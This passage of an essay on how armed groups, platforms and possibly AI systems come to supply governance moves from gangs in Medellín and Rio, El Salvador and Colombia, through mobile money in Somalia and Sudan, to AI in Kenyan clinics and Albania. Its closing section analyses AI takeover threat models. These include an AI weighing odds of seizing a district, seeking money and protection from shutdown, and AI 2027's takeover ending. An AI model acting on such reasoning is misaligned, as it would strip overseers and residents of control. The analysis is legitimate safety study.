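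This pattern could discourage politicians from helping the areas that gangs control most. A mayor with four years in office and enough money for 40 workers would win more approval by sending them where the state already works well. Blattman and colleagues call this a "neglect trap" and present it as a hypothesis, since it comes from comparing two halves of a modest sample. The pattern also disappeared when they sorted the areas by how visible police and city staff had been on the streets.

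Gang rule did not fall in either half. *State-building on the Margin* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, estimated that the combos' governing hardly changed across all 80 areas, with a margin of error that ruled out a drop of more than 4.3%. Some gang members had suggested they would be relieved if the city did more, because they found keeping order tedious and unprofitable. But a combo also keeps order to protect its drug sales, and the city workers did nothing to reduce those. Two-thirds of the workers said the local combo never interfered with them.

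More police might not have helped either, because combos governed more on blocks where the 1987 border changes had brought the state closer. J-PAL's *Contesting Criminal Gang Governance in Medellin*, a summary from a research network that runs randomised trials, recommends that governments also reduce gangs' income.

### Village grants in Afghanistan

The Afghan government tried to compete with the Taliban through the National Solidarity Programme, its largest development programme. Each village elected a council by secret ballot, with equal numbers of men and women. The village then received $200 per household, up to $60,000, for projects the council chose, such as a well, a road or a literacy course. Foreign donors paid and aid organisations carried out the work, but they presented the programme to villagers as the government's.

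*Winning Hearts and Minds* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2016) describes a trial in 500 villages across ten districts. Half of the villages, chosen at random, received the programme in 2007, and the rest had to wait until 2011. The researchers surveyed villagers and used military reports to count nearby attacks.

*Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2025) reports final results that differed sharply by region. In the interior, the programme reduced violence, improved people's economic circumstances and increased support for the government, but near the Pakistani border it increased violence. According to the American Economic Association's *Development programs in war zones* (2025), the interior results came from eight districts and lasted for the four years of the study, while the border results came from only two districts.

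The researchers' explanation is that insurgents in the interior were mostly local men who relied on their neighbours for food, shelter and information. A farmer pleased with a new canal could hurt them by refusing to help. Many fighters near the border came from outside and could retreat to Pakistan, so they didn't need local help. They were therefore free to attack a canal and frighten a village to stop the government from gaining influence there.

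Because of the random draw, the programme probably caused these changes. But foreign fighters were not distributed across districts at random, so the reason for the regional difference is less certain. The researchers tested ethnicity, opium production and earlier violence as explanations and rejected them. Yet an earlier version of the study, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov's *Winning Hearts and Minds through Development*, concluded that the programme failed where violence was already high. The study also had only two border districts, so it is hard to rule out other differences between them and the interior as the cause.

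The trial also left out the southern provinces because they were too dangerous. The government and its partners could already work in the villages they chose, so the trial is better evidence about keeping support in a village than about recapturing one from the Taliban. The Taliban took the whole country ten years after the trial ended, despite any support gained through the grants.

### The police occupation of Rio's favelas

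Rio de Janeiro used force first and promised services afterwards. Before the 2014 World Cup and the 2016 Olympics, the state government created Pacifying Police Units (UPPs, from the Portuguese initials). Special forces, sometimes with the army, entered a favela on a date they had announced in advance. Some months later, newly trained officers moved in permanently. Their commanders held meetings with residents, and some had officers arbitrate quarrels over noise and rubbish or teach children karate. The programme began in one favela in 2008 and grew to more than 160, with over 10,000 officers.

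At first, far fewer people died. Magaloni, Franco Vivanco and Melo (2019) report in *Killing in the Slums* that killings by police fell by more than 68% and homicides by 40% between 2008 and 2013. They estimate that the UPPs reduced fatal police shootings by 45% compared with the earlier, more militarised policing.

The effect on each favela depended on who had ruled it before. Magaloni and colleagues distinguish five types of criminal rule. The gangs they call "insurgent" fight the police but, unlike rebels, don't want to replace the state.

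| Type | How it rules | After the police moved in |
|---|---|---|
| Insurgent | Fights the police; keeps order and helps residents | More gun battles, killings and common crime |
| Symbiotic | Pays off officials; keeps order and helps residents | More killings and common crime |
| Bandit | Fights the police with less firepower; treats residents ruthlessly | Fewer gun battles and killings |
| Predatory | Works with officials to extort money from residents | Less extortion and robbery |
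| Split | Rival groups fight over the area | Fewer gun battles and killings |

An invented example shows how the same police work can produce opposite results. Suppose the police can limit robberies in any favela to 30 a year. In one favela, a gang that punished thieves had kept the number at 10. In another, gang members robbed people themselves, and there were 60 robberies a year. When the police replace both gangs, robberies triple in the first favela and halve in the second.

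Residents seem to have judged the police by this comparison. In a survey of 5,300 people, residents of favelas where crime had spread after the police arrived tended to want the UPP to leave. Where safety had improved, people were more likely to accept the police as legitimate. Abuse by officers made people much less likely to accept them.

Police could therefore do the most good by removing the gangs that treat residents worst. But Magaloni and colleagues argue that governments usually go after groups that threaten officials or the upper classes, and rarely act against Rio's militias.

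The UPP results are less secure than those of a randomised trial because the state chose which favelas to occupy and when. It began with favelas near the wealthy beach districts, and those favelas may have been changing in other ways. The researchers based their five types on fieldwork in six areas, though they also checked the types against thousands of anonymous tips from across the city.

The occupation didn't last in its original form. A social programme meant to accompany it ran out of money after a couple of years, which left the police to deal with poverty and poor services alone. In 2017 police killed 1,127 people in the state, almost as many as before the UPPs.

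### The raid of October 2025

On 28 October 2025, about 2,500 police officers raided Alemão and Penha, two neighbouring groups of favelas controlled by Comando Vermelho. More than 120 people died, including at least four police officers, which made it the deadliest police operation in Brazil's history. The next day, residents carried dozens of bodies out of nearby woods and laid them in a square.

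Magaloni and colleagues used Alemão as their example of insurgent rule, the type under which police intervention is most likely to turn a favela into a battlefield. The army occupied Alemão for a year and a half before eight UPPs opened there in 2012. Yet 13 years later, Comando Vermelho was strong enough to fight a battle there.

Rio's governor called the raid a success, while President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva condemned the killings. Polls taken soon afterwards found that most people in Rio approved. But the main target, a senior Comando Vermelho leader, escaped, and the police did not stay in large numbers, so a resident who had relied on the traffickers to punish a thief would still have had nobody else to ask.

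### El Salvador's mass arrests

El Salvador removed its gangs far more completely. In March 2022, gangs killed 87 people in three days, and President Nayib Bukele's government declared a state of emergency. Police could arrest people without telling them why and hold them for 15 days, up from three, before bringing them to a judge. Parliament renewed these powers month after month. By the end of 2024, the government had arrested more than 80,000 people, over 1% of the population.

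El Salvador's official homicide rate was above 100 per 100,000 people in 2015, about 18 in 2021 and about 2 in 2024. Most of the fall came before the mass arrests. One possible reason is that officials had secretly bargained with gang leaders for fewer murders, as the US Treasury alleged in 2021 and Bukele denied. The later fall, from 18 to 2, is still very large, although the official count leaves out people killed by the security forces. By most accounts, the gangs' extortion of shops and bus companies also dropped sharply.

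These gangs had provided little order, so the state had little to replace. Lessing and colleagues cite research showing that repressive gangs in San Salvador, the capital, restricted local development. In the terms used for Rio, they were closest to the predatory and split types, where police intervention helped. A shopkeeper who had paid a gang only to be left alone lost nothing when its members went to prison. Residents of São Paulo's outskirts might lose more under the same policy, and mass arrests could strengthen the PCC, which rules from prison.

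Bukele won re-election in February 2024 with nearly 85% of the vote. Fear is unlikely to account for support on this scale, though some people may be afraid to criticise a government that can jail them without explanation.

Many of the people arrested had no connection to gangs. In late 2024 Bukele said the government had released about 8,000 innocent people, roughly one in ten of those arrested. Tens of thousands of others were still awaiting trial, and a 2023 law allows courts to try up to 900 defendants together. Human rights groups have recorded hundreds of deaths in custody.

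The policy can be popular despite these injustices because they directly affect a small share of voters, while nearly everyone else can walk to work more safely. If each of the 8,000 people released had four close relatives, the wrongful arrests would have directly affected 40,000 people, less than 1% of the country.

### Colombia after FARC

Colombia removed its largest rebel group, FARC, through a 2016 peace deal, and most of the group's fighters gave up their weapons the following year. Rural violence fell at first. But the state did not establish itself everywhere FARC had ruled, and other armed groups moved in, including groups of FARC fighters who had rejected the deal or later abandoned it.

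By 2025 the fighting was harming civilians more than at any time in a decade, according to the Red Cross report covered in ICTJ's *Armed Conflict Last Year in Colombia Hit Civilians the Hardest* (2026). The number of people displaced doubled in a year to 235,000, and the number whom armed groups confined to their towns and villages almost doubled. Smaller groups were taxing businesses and intimidating civilians as they competed for areas that FARC had once dominated.

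Residents may find this competition worse than FARC's rule, since a trader who once paid one group may now have to pay two. In January 2025, fighting between former FARC units and the ELN, another guerrilla army, drove tens of thousands of people from their homes in Catatumbo, near the Venezuelan border.

Some villages probably need a replacement for a departing armed group more than others do. When FARC left Librea, where it had settled every quarrel, someone else had to start judging disputes. In nearby Zama, the peasant leaders had never stopped judging them. If this difference matters, a government short of judges should send them first to places like Librea, and could rely for longer on local leaders in places like Zama.

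### Where replacement has held

The successes are fairly recent or short-lived. Researchers followed the Afghan villages for four years and the Medellín areas for 20 months. Rio's early gains lasted about five years, and El Salvador's mass arrests began only in 2022.

Better services helped most where the state could already deliver them, as in the Afghan interior and the half of Medellín's areas where the state was stronger. They didn't remove groups that had another source of strength, such as the drug income of Medellín's combos or the refuge available to insurgents near Pakistan. A government that starts with services alone may therefore improve life in a neighbourhood without ending armed rule there.

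Force can end armed rule, but the state then has to provide the services residents got from the group. This is easiest where the group mostly robbed them. Where the group kept order, the police have to do so at least as well from the day they arrive, and continue after news coverage ends. Soldiers can guard a street, but they can't easily replace a lender or a land court. Lebanon's restrictions on Hezbollah's lender, for example, didn't give borrowers a working bank.

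States that removed these groups quickly have also violated people's rights. El Salvador jailed thousands of innocent people, and in July 2025 its parliament abolished presidential term limits, which may make it harder for voters to end the state of emergency if they tire of it. Egypt kept the Brotherhood's hospitals open, but its security forces had already killed hundreds of the movement's supporters. Rio's first UPPs suggest that a less violent approach is possible, since killings by police fell while the program was expanding. But that approach required thousands of officers and more money for services than the state was willing to keep spending.

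El Salvador also has to decide whether to release its prisoners. If it does, the gangs may form again in neighbourhoods where many young men have few other ways to earn a living. If it doesn't, it will have to keep paying to hold tens of thousands of people, some of whom have never had a trial.

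## Can digital platforms take over functions of a weak state?

Most of the providers described so far had gunmen, and many controlled territory. Technology companies usually have neither, yet some do work that people elsewhere expect from a government. The economic sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta, in *Cloud Empires* (2022), calls digital platforms "institutions as powerful as the state". If a buyer on an online marketplace pays for a camera that never arrives, the marketplace can refund her and expel the seller, enforcing the contract much as a small-claims court would. Lehdonvirta thinks people can't easily leave these platforms, because there is usually no other platform to go to.

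His best-known examples are American firms such as Amazon and Uber, most of whose customers also have working courts and banks. In a country with a weak state, a platform may be the only provider of such services.

### Phone dollars in Somalia

Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and its banks followed, wiping out the savings of hundreds of thousands of people. Businessmen with links to militias then had Somali shillings printed abroad and shipped in. People preferred dollars, but shops could not give change smaller than a dollar. In 2009 Hormuud, a telecoms company in Mogadishu, began letting customers hold dollars on their phones and send them to one another through a service now called EVC Plus.

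*War, Peace and the Circulation of Mobile Money Across the Somali Territories* (Iazzolino and Stremlau, 2023) explains how mobile money spread. Agents first signed up traders who already paid their staff in dollars. The staff then had money on their phones and wanted to spend it, so shops began to accept it, and people in the cities needed cash less and less.

The World Bank's *Protecting Somalia's growing mobile money consumers* reports that by 2018 Somalis were making about 155 million mobile payments a month, worth $2.7 billion, or about $17 each on average. More than two thirds of all payments relied on mobile money, according to *Somalis changed the face of money transfers worldwide* (Collins 2022). Zawya's *Reforming Somalia's banking sector amid crisis and opportunity* reports that 82% of adults use a phone for financial transactions, while fewer than 9% have a bank account.

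Figures for EVC Plus alone are less reliable. Hormuud claims that about 90% of the population uses it. Dawan Africa's *Somalia's mobile money giant embraces transparency with new customer feature* puts its payments at just over $3 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the annual total implied by the World Bank's monthly figure for all services.

Phone companies also handle some disputes. Telesom, Hormuud's sister company in the breakaway region of Somaliland, can freeze a customer's money or return a payment to the sender without the recipient's consent. It can also look up call records, which helps it find suspected thieves more efficiently than the government's police. But it can't punish anyone, and it passes the cases it can't settle to the police or clan elders. This supports Lehdonvirta's argument up to a point, since the company handles the early stages of a dispute but leaves the rest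 to people with more authority.

Hormuud ran its payment service without a licence until February 2021, when the central bank gave it the country's first. Until then, the government had little control over the service, though it had become the everyday currency. The World Bank warned in 2018 that no rule required phone companies to hold a real dollar for every dollar on their customers' phones, so customers had no guarantee of getting cash back.

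Al-Shabaab banned phone money soon after it appeared, calling it un-Islamic. Iazzolino and Stremlau think the real reason was that the group struggled to monitor the payments. A security editor quoted by Dawan Africa suggests instead that al-Shabaab feared the payments would expose its own finances. The ban was so unpopular that the group soon relaxed it, and the service continued with a limit of $200 per transfer. Al-Shabaab could punish anyone it caught paying by phone, but it apparently decided that the ban wasn't worth the anger it caused.

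Hormuud has no army to guard its masts. Like other Somali phone companies, it hires people from powerful local clans, whose relatives then have a duty to help settle disputes over damaged property. The companies also pay whoever controls the area. In 2011 a Sufi militia expelled Hormuud from part of central Somalia for a few weeks for not paying $2,000 a month. Iazzolino and Stremlau say the companies clearly pay al-Shabaab substantial amounts too, though the details are obscure.

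A think tank claimed that al-Shabaab had forced Hormuud into an alliance and scared off the company's rivals (Nation's *Somalia's biggest telco in 'forced' alliance with Shabaab, study says* (2019)). Hormuud called the claim outrageous. The evidence that Hormuud pays al-Shabaab is much stronger than the evidence for an alliance, because the group demands money from almost every large business within its reach.

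### When the payments stop

In December 2016, Hormuud's mobile money service, EVC Plus, stopped working and Mogadishu came to a standstill. Hundreds of people queued at the company's headquarters to find out what had happened (Radio Dalsan's *Mogadishu activists at standstill as EVC PLUS service interrupted* (2016)). The system crashed again in August 2019, cutting off millions of people before engineers restored it. Hiiraan Online (2019) couldn't reach the company for an explanation. A Somali family that keeps its money on a phone may be unable to buy food during an outage, whereas people with cash in their pockets can still spend it when a bank closes for a day.

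Governments and armies can also cause outages. From November 2018, the authorities in the town of Buloburde shut down Hormuud's network for six hours every morning, hoping to prevent al-Shabaab attacks. Shopkeepers could not take phone payments during those hours (Radio Ergo's *Traders in Buloburde, Hiran, lose out in security shutdown*, 2019). In January 2026, Hormuud accused Kenyan forces of destroying its equipment in a drought-stricken area, which it said cut off 20,000 to 30,000 people (Dawan Africa's *Somalia's top telcom firm accuses Kenyan forces of network hub destruction*).

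### Why customers stay

A payment service becomes more useful as more people join it, which economists call a network effect. Suppose being able to pay everyone else in town is worth $100 a month to each resident. A rival service offers better fraud protection, worth another $30 a month to each user. If everyone switched, each resident would get $130 of value instead of $100. But a resident who switches alone gets only $30, because there is nobody to pay on the new service.

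She would gain by moving only if more than 35% of the town had already gone. At 35%, the old service is worth $65 to her, and so is the new one ($35 plus $30). The rival therefore has to persuade about 350 people to accept a worse deal before anyone benefits. In Somalia, the money-transfer company Dahabshiil tried something like this in 2015, when it launched its own phone money through Somtel, a phone company in which it was a major shareholder. Somtel spent heavily on its network but struggled to catch up with Hormuud and its sister companies.

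The problem disappears if customers of either service can pay customers of the other. Both services are then worth $100 for payments, and the rival's extra $30 in value is enough to attract people one at a time. A customer may still lose something by switching, such as a number that all her buyers know or a record of who owes her money. If keeping it is worth $40 to her, she will stay even though the rival is better.

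Somalia's government has started to connect the country's payment services. The Central Bank of Somalia's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the rollout of an instant payment system meant to work across providers, and preparations to bring back the Somali shilling. If many customers leave Hormuud once they can pay anyone from any service, network effects were probably the main reason they had stayed. If few leave, trust or switching costs may matter more.

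A network's hold on its customers differs from fear because the company doesn't have to watch or threaten them. Each customer's neighbours keep her there by using the same service. The hold also differs from gratitude, since a customer who hates the company still loses money by leaving. But it could end more suddenly than gratitude usually does. If 40% of the town moved to the rival at once, the rest would have good reason to follow. The people of Toribío faced a similar problem, because confronting FARC was much safer if hundreds of others did it too.

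### Facebook in Myanmar

Under military rule, a SIM card in Myanmar could cost up to $1,000, according to the International Crisis Group's *Myanmar's Military Struggles to Control the Virtual Battlefield* (2021). A new government opened the phone market to competition after 2011, and millions of people came online for the first time, most of them through Facebook. Many used it as their newspaper, business directory and search engine. The government also posted many official notices on Facebook, which gave people another reason to trust what they read there.

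Facebook could therefore decide who addressed most of the country, but for years it was negligent and did little with this power. At one point it had only one Burmese speaker to review reported posts, according to Media Matters. In 2014 a woman in Mandalay took a bribe to falsely accuse two Muslim colleagues of rape, and the story drew thousands of reactions on Facebook.

In August 2018 UN investigators reported on the Myanmar army's campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in which at least 10,000 people had died. Facebook then banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, whose two pages had 1.3 million and almost 3 million followers (Thura Swiss' *Facebook bans military related pages*). Myanmar's elected government could hardly have done this itself, since it did not control the army.

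People in Myanmar paid more attention to Facebook's ban than to the killings. WRAL's *In Myanmar, a Facebook Blackout Brings More Anger Than a Genocide Charge* describes users debating on Facebook whether to boycott it. They evidently doubted the company's right to silence their leaders, but could not reach as many people anywhere else. A government spokesman said officials had called the company to ask why it had imposed the ban. By June 2020 the army was back on Facebook with two new accounts, according to Radio Free Asia's *Critics Warn of Deception as Myanmar Military Returns to Facebook* (2020).

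After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, it ordered internet providers to block Facebook, but millions of people kept using it (BNI's *Right to information and social media freedom still strictly restricted*). Human Rights Myanmar found that news organisations' output on Facebook had grown by 18%, even though the army treated much of their work as a crime. In the same study, the group concluded that most people distrusted the army and avoided its propaganda, so using the platform where officials posted notices had not made them loyal to those officials.

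The army did better at controlling access to Facebook. It shut down the internet in some areas, changed the law to get users' data and sent phone companies daily instructions on what to block. A woman in one area without internet told BNI that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, met only about 20% of local needs.

### Satellite dishes in Sudan

War broke out in April 2023 between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, and fighters looted or wrecked phone masts across the west. In February 2024, nearly 30 million people lost their connection for close to a month after RSF attacks on the headquarters of the three main phone companies, according to Geeska. The army had also ordered companies to cut off areas under RSF control. An expert quoted by Madibu in *Three Years of Blackouts in Western Sudan* says both sides cut networks to deny each other revenue,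 since phone companies pay about 40% of their earnings in taxes.

People who lost the internet also lost access to their money. The banks had collapsed, and millions could reach their savings only through an app called Bankak. TRT World's *Smuggled Starlink dishes bring internet lifeline in war-torn Sudan* describes a man in the town of Tamboul who used a shared dish to receive money from his son in Saudi Arabia, then sent it to a dealer who gave him cash.

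Starlink was not officially available in Sudan, so smugglers brought the dishes in. In El Fasher, in the western region of Darfur, a kit cost 3 million Sudanese pounds and the subscription $160 a month (Pan-African News Wire, *Three Years of Silence*, 2026). Most people had to share, and RSF fighters charged for access. In one village, they set up a dish in the square every morning and left with the takings in the evening. A Sudanese editor told the Committee to Protect Journalists that an hour could cost up to 3,500 pounds, or a little over $3 at the street rate.

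The villagers got a real service for this money, but the RSF had helped create the need for it. It had refused to let phone companies restore their networks in Khartoum and neighbouring Gezira state, according to Global Voices' *Starlink in Sudan* (2024). In another case, which looks more like plain extortion, the RSF charged a café owner 150,000 pounds a day, about $140, for permission to offer Starlink to his customers.

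Sudan's army banned Starlink in December 2023. About two months later it promised to donate dishes to residents of Omdurman, a city next to Khartoum that it partly controlled, and people there got online for free. Both the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) were then supplying a foreign company's service to civilians under their control, though only the RSF seems to have run it as a business.

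The RSF could also take the service away. After it captured El Fasher in October 2025, a displaced resident told Darfur24 that fighters had seized Starlink equipment and phones from homes and a hospital, and that every combat vehicle now carried a dish. Around the end of that year, RSF authorities cut the phone company Zain's service in West Darfur, where people had been travelling from other states to recover their bank and social media accounts. An employee said Zain could restore the network at once if the authorities agreed.

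These accounts were hard to replace because they held people's money and proved their identity. A family that lost its phone number could lose its savings even if no one stole them. The journalist Mohamed Suleiman Atim got a working SIM card and his national identity card back only after fleeing to Port Sudan, on the other side of the country.

People in Sudan rely on Starlink whether or not they like its owner. Musk had helped lead cuts to American aid that hit Sudan hard, but a Sudanese journalist quoted in Semafor's *Musk's Starlink increasingly vital to protests* (2026) wrote that people there "don't have the luxury" of hating him. Users also have reason to fear going online. A network engineer told Sudan Tribune that some displaced people who did so had then received threatening messages accusing them of contacting the army, and nobody knew how the senders had found them.

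In Somalia, by contrast, Iazzolino and Stremlau describe pride in mobile money across political divides. Customers may therefore see Hormuud as legitimate as well as necessary, though their pride in the service doesn't show that they think its owners have a right to decide how everyone pays.

### Can governments and users say no?

A serious objection to Lehdonvirta's comparison of platforms with the state is that users can leave a platform, and governments can license, tax or ban it. Governments can rarely do that to a rebel army. A company also can't conscript anyone or stop a soldier from burning down a phone mast.

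The bans show how much harm using this power can do. Before Hormuud existed, the Barakaat group was Somalia's largest telecoms and money-transfer business. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States froze its assets over suspected links to al-Qaeda, and thousands of customers lost access to their savings. The next year, three new companies, including Hormuud, grew out of what was left of Barakaat. Somalis still needed to phone relatives and send money, so the ban mainly changed who provided these services. Millions of people in Myanmar stayed on Facebook after it was banned, and Sudan's army partly reversed its ban on Starlink within months.

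Licensing causes less harm, but it came 12 years after Hormuud launched its service, when the government could hardly refuse. Connecting rival services may be the better remedy, because it weakens the company's hold without cutting anyone off.

Unarmed providers remain exposed to people with guns. Al-Shabaab collects money from Hormuud, Myanmar's army gives orders to phone companies, and the RSF decides who may use a satellite dish in many places it controls. All three countries are at war, so these cases don't show how often this would happen in a weak but peaceful state. Still, armed people seem likely to interfere wherever a digital service depends on equipment they can reach, since they can charge for access without knowing how the equipment works.

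The RSF depends on Starlink too. Its leader, known as Hemeti, used the dishes to get around the army's blockade and run his operations (Africa Intelligence's *Starlink proves to be double-edged sword for Hemeti* (2026)). SpaceX could cut him off remotely, but his victims also use the service. According to Condia, when Starlink told customers it planned to end roaming in countries where it had no licence, including Sudan, aid organisations wrote an open letter urging Musk to keep the service running. They argued that civilians and local relief volunteers relied on it to save lives.

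## Could an AI that supplies vital services entrench itself the same way?

An AI system that people depend on could give power to the company or government that runs it, much as Hezbollah's clinics help Hezbollah. It could also serve a hidden aim while doing its job well enough to keep people's trust. An insider might have planted the aim, or it might have emerged in training without the operator noticing. Finally, an AI might act on its own behalf, making itself useful so that people would not switch it off.

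No AI is known to have gained authority over a population on its own account. The evidence so far comes from services that people run with an AI's help.

### AI advice in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there see clinical officers, who are not doctors but have a three-year diploma. In January 2025 Penda introduced a version of its tool AI Consult that checks the clinicians' notes as they work. A green mark means the tool has found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert warns of a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before going on. The advice comes from OpenAI's model GPT-4o.

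*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Many of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

A randomised trial was less conclusive about patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but chance could easily explain a gap that size. One of the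 researchers said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The tool had limited authority over the clinicians. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases. They partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in the rest. The panel thought the clinicians' choices were justified in only 28% of cases. A manager seeing these figures might reasonably give clinicians less freedom to ignore the alerts. The AI would then gain more control over treatment because a person had a good reason to give it that control.

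Both groups of patients were equally satisfied, so they don't seem to have noticed any difference. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public that an alert prompted her to check a baby's heart, and that she heard a sign of a defect she would otherwise have missed. His parents may well be grateful, but probably to her and the clinic rather than to OpenAI.

There are also signs that Penda could manage without this particular AI. The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the earlier study, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes that caused these alerts. Penda also designed the tool so that another company's model could replace GPT-4o.

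OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) announced that OpenAI and the Gates Foundation, which funded the trial, aim to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda, with $50 million in money, technology and support. According to GeekWire, the tools will help with patient intake, triage and referrals, and the two organisations say they will not replace health workers. But OpenAI estimates that sub-Saharan Africa is short of about 5.6 million health workers, so some clinics may have nobody to do the work if the tools stop. Adegoke (2026) points out in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* that the programme began about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency. Clinics are less able to refuse a donor's terms when they have just lost another donor.

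### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, unveiled an AI called Diella as a minister overseeing public procurement, according to EUISS (2025), the European Union's security think tank. A week later, Diella told parliament that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025).

Rama argued for Diella on the grounds that a machine has no friends to favour. He told the New York Times that Albania was a country of cousins, where fully fair dealings are hard to achieve (Ta Nea, *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό*, 2026). Albanians already relied heavily on digital government. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) cites a government figure that 95% of public services are digital.

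People still decide what Diella is for and what it says. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that a state agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The German broadcaster DW notes that others may write its script. By September 2026, investigators were examining whether the same agency had helped rig public tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation doesn't show that Diella favoured anyone. But an official could steer a road contract to a friend without corrupting the software, by writing the requirements so that only the friend's firm met them. The software would still score every bid correctly.

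Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, has tried to stop it. She had agreed to play a virtual assistant on the government's website but says nobody asked her about playing a minister. In early 2026 a court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's case continue. Rama has kept promoting the project, and that September he told the UN General Assembly that it made public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)). So far Rama has probably gained the most from Diella.

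### Why a government might stop listening

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power even if no AI ever tried to take it. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and apply the law. If AI did most of this work, a government could safely ignore unhappy citizens.

If taxes on wages bring in 80% of a state's revenue, a general strike that cuts wages by a tenth costs the state 8% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies replaced most of that money and wage taxes brought in only 10%, the same strike would cost the state 1%. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to states funded by oil, which need less from their citizens and tend to give them less say.

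Hezbollah's case suggests that money is only part of the explanation. Despite its Iranian funding, it put its fighters first when cash ran short, because it still needed people to fight. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest if machines replace soldiers and police as well as taxpayers. A government that relies on police officers has to consider that they might refuse to fire on a crowd.

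No past government is a full test of this, because even the richest oil states needed people to staff their armies and ministries. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push governments towards automation, since a state that insists on human officials may fall behind one that doesn't. But a government could still reserve some posts, such as judges and police commanders, for people and accept the disadvantage.

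### When would an AI seek power for itself?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three ways an AI could disempower people. It could dominate them by holding illegitimate power over what they do. It could incapacitate them by taking away their ability to build good lives, for example by leaving them without food or shelter. Or it could disenfranchise humanity, so that people no longer influenced the direction of civilisation. An AI could dominate a town with excellent clinics without incapacitating its residents, who might not mind until they disagreed with a decision.

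The usual argument that an AI would seek power starts from the idea that power is useful. Bales uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's definition of power as something that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. An AI trained to run clinics well could do more with a bigger budget, and it couldn't run them at all if somebody switched it off. It might therefore seek money and protection from shutdown even though nobody gave it either as a goal.

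Whether this would be worth the risk depends on what the AI could achieve without it. Suppose an AI values full control of a district at 100, its present job at 80 and being shut down at 0. If a failed attempt to take control would lead to its shutdown, the attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of success. But if the operator plans to replace the AI, and its present job is therefore worth only 10, a chance of just over 10% is enough. An AI that cared only about finishing today's work might never find the attempt worthwhile, because gaining control would take too long.

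Force might also be a poor way to get power. Bales points out that people would retaliate, perhaps with the help of other AIs, so an AI might do better to trade with people. It could offer good services in exchange. He also suggests that an AI would have most reason to control people if its abilities were middling. A weak AI couldn't do it, and a very strong one would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger. The strong AI might leave people alone, but it would have no reason to keep running their clinics. Bales guesses that AIs won't seek power without limit.

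*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how an AI's usefulness could lead to a takeover. In the darker of its two endings, officials keep giving an AI more authority because its advice works, and it kills nearly everyone once it no longer needs humans. The early steps are plausible because each official has a good reason to take them, as a Penda manager might. But the scenario only describes what could happen, and isn't evidence that any AI has such aims.

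### One district, three services

Suppose a company runs an AI under a government contract in a district of 200,000 people that has few doctors and no working court. The AI decides which clinic patients need help first, chooses which households receive food aid, and rules on disputes over land and debt.

The AI would be cheap. Penda paid about 4 cents per patient for its model. At that price, two clinic visits a year would cost $16,000 for everyone in the district and $800,000 for ten million people, not counting staff, computers and internet connections. Unlike a Taliban judge, who could hear only one case at a time, the AI could work in every village at once.

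The company would want to renew its contract and the governor who signed it would want votes, so both would have a motive to govern well, or at least to appear to. Either could benefit even if the AI had no motive of its own.

The source of the company's revenue would affect how it treated people. If a foreign donor paid a fixed sum, the company would lose little when residents became poorer. If it charged a fee for each dispute, it would earn more from a quarrelsome district, just as the guarantor in the Naples horse market profited from distrust. An AI acting on its own behalf would also need revenue, since it would have to pay for electricity and chips or persuade somebody else to.

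The company's strongest hold over the district would come from its records on residents. Al-Shabaab needed an intelligence wing to find out what people owned, but residents would tell the AI about their illnesses, debts and lack of food because they wanted help. If the company held the only usable copy of these records, replacing it could leave clinics without patients' histories and aid workers without a list of who needs help. The difficulty of switching also keeps people on digital platforms, but here it would affect a whole district at once. The government could avoid most of this difficulty by keeping its own copy of the records in a form that a rival company could use.

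Residents who won land cases would have a reason to keep the AI, just as people who won cases in Taliban courts had a reason to fear the Taliban's departure. But the district's police would enforce the AI's rulings and would remain after the company left, so the rulings could stay in force under a new provider. Winners would have more reason to keep the AI if nobody could explain how it had reached its rulings, because every loser could then demand a new hearing.

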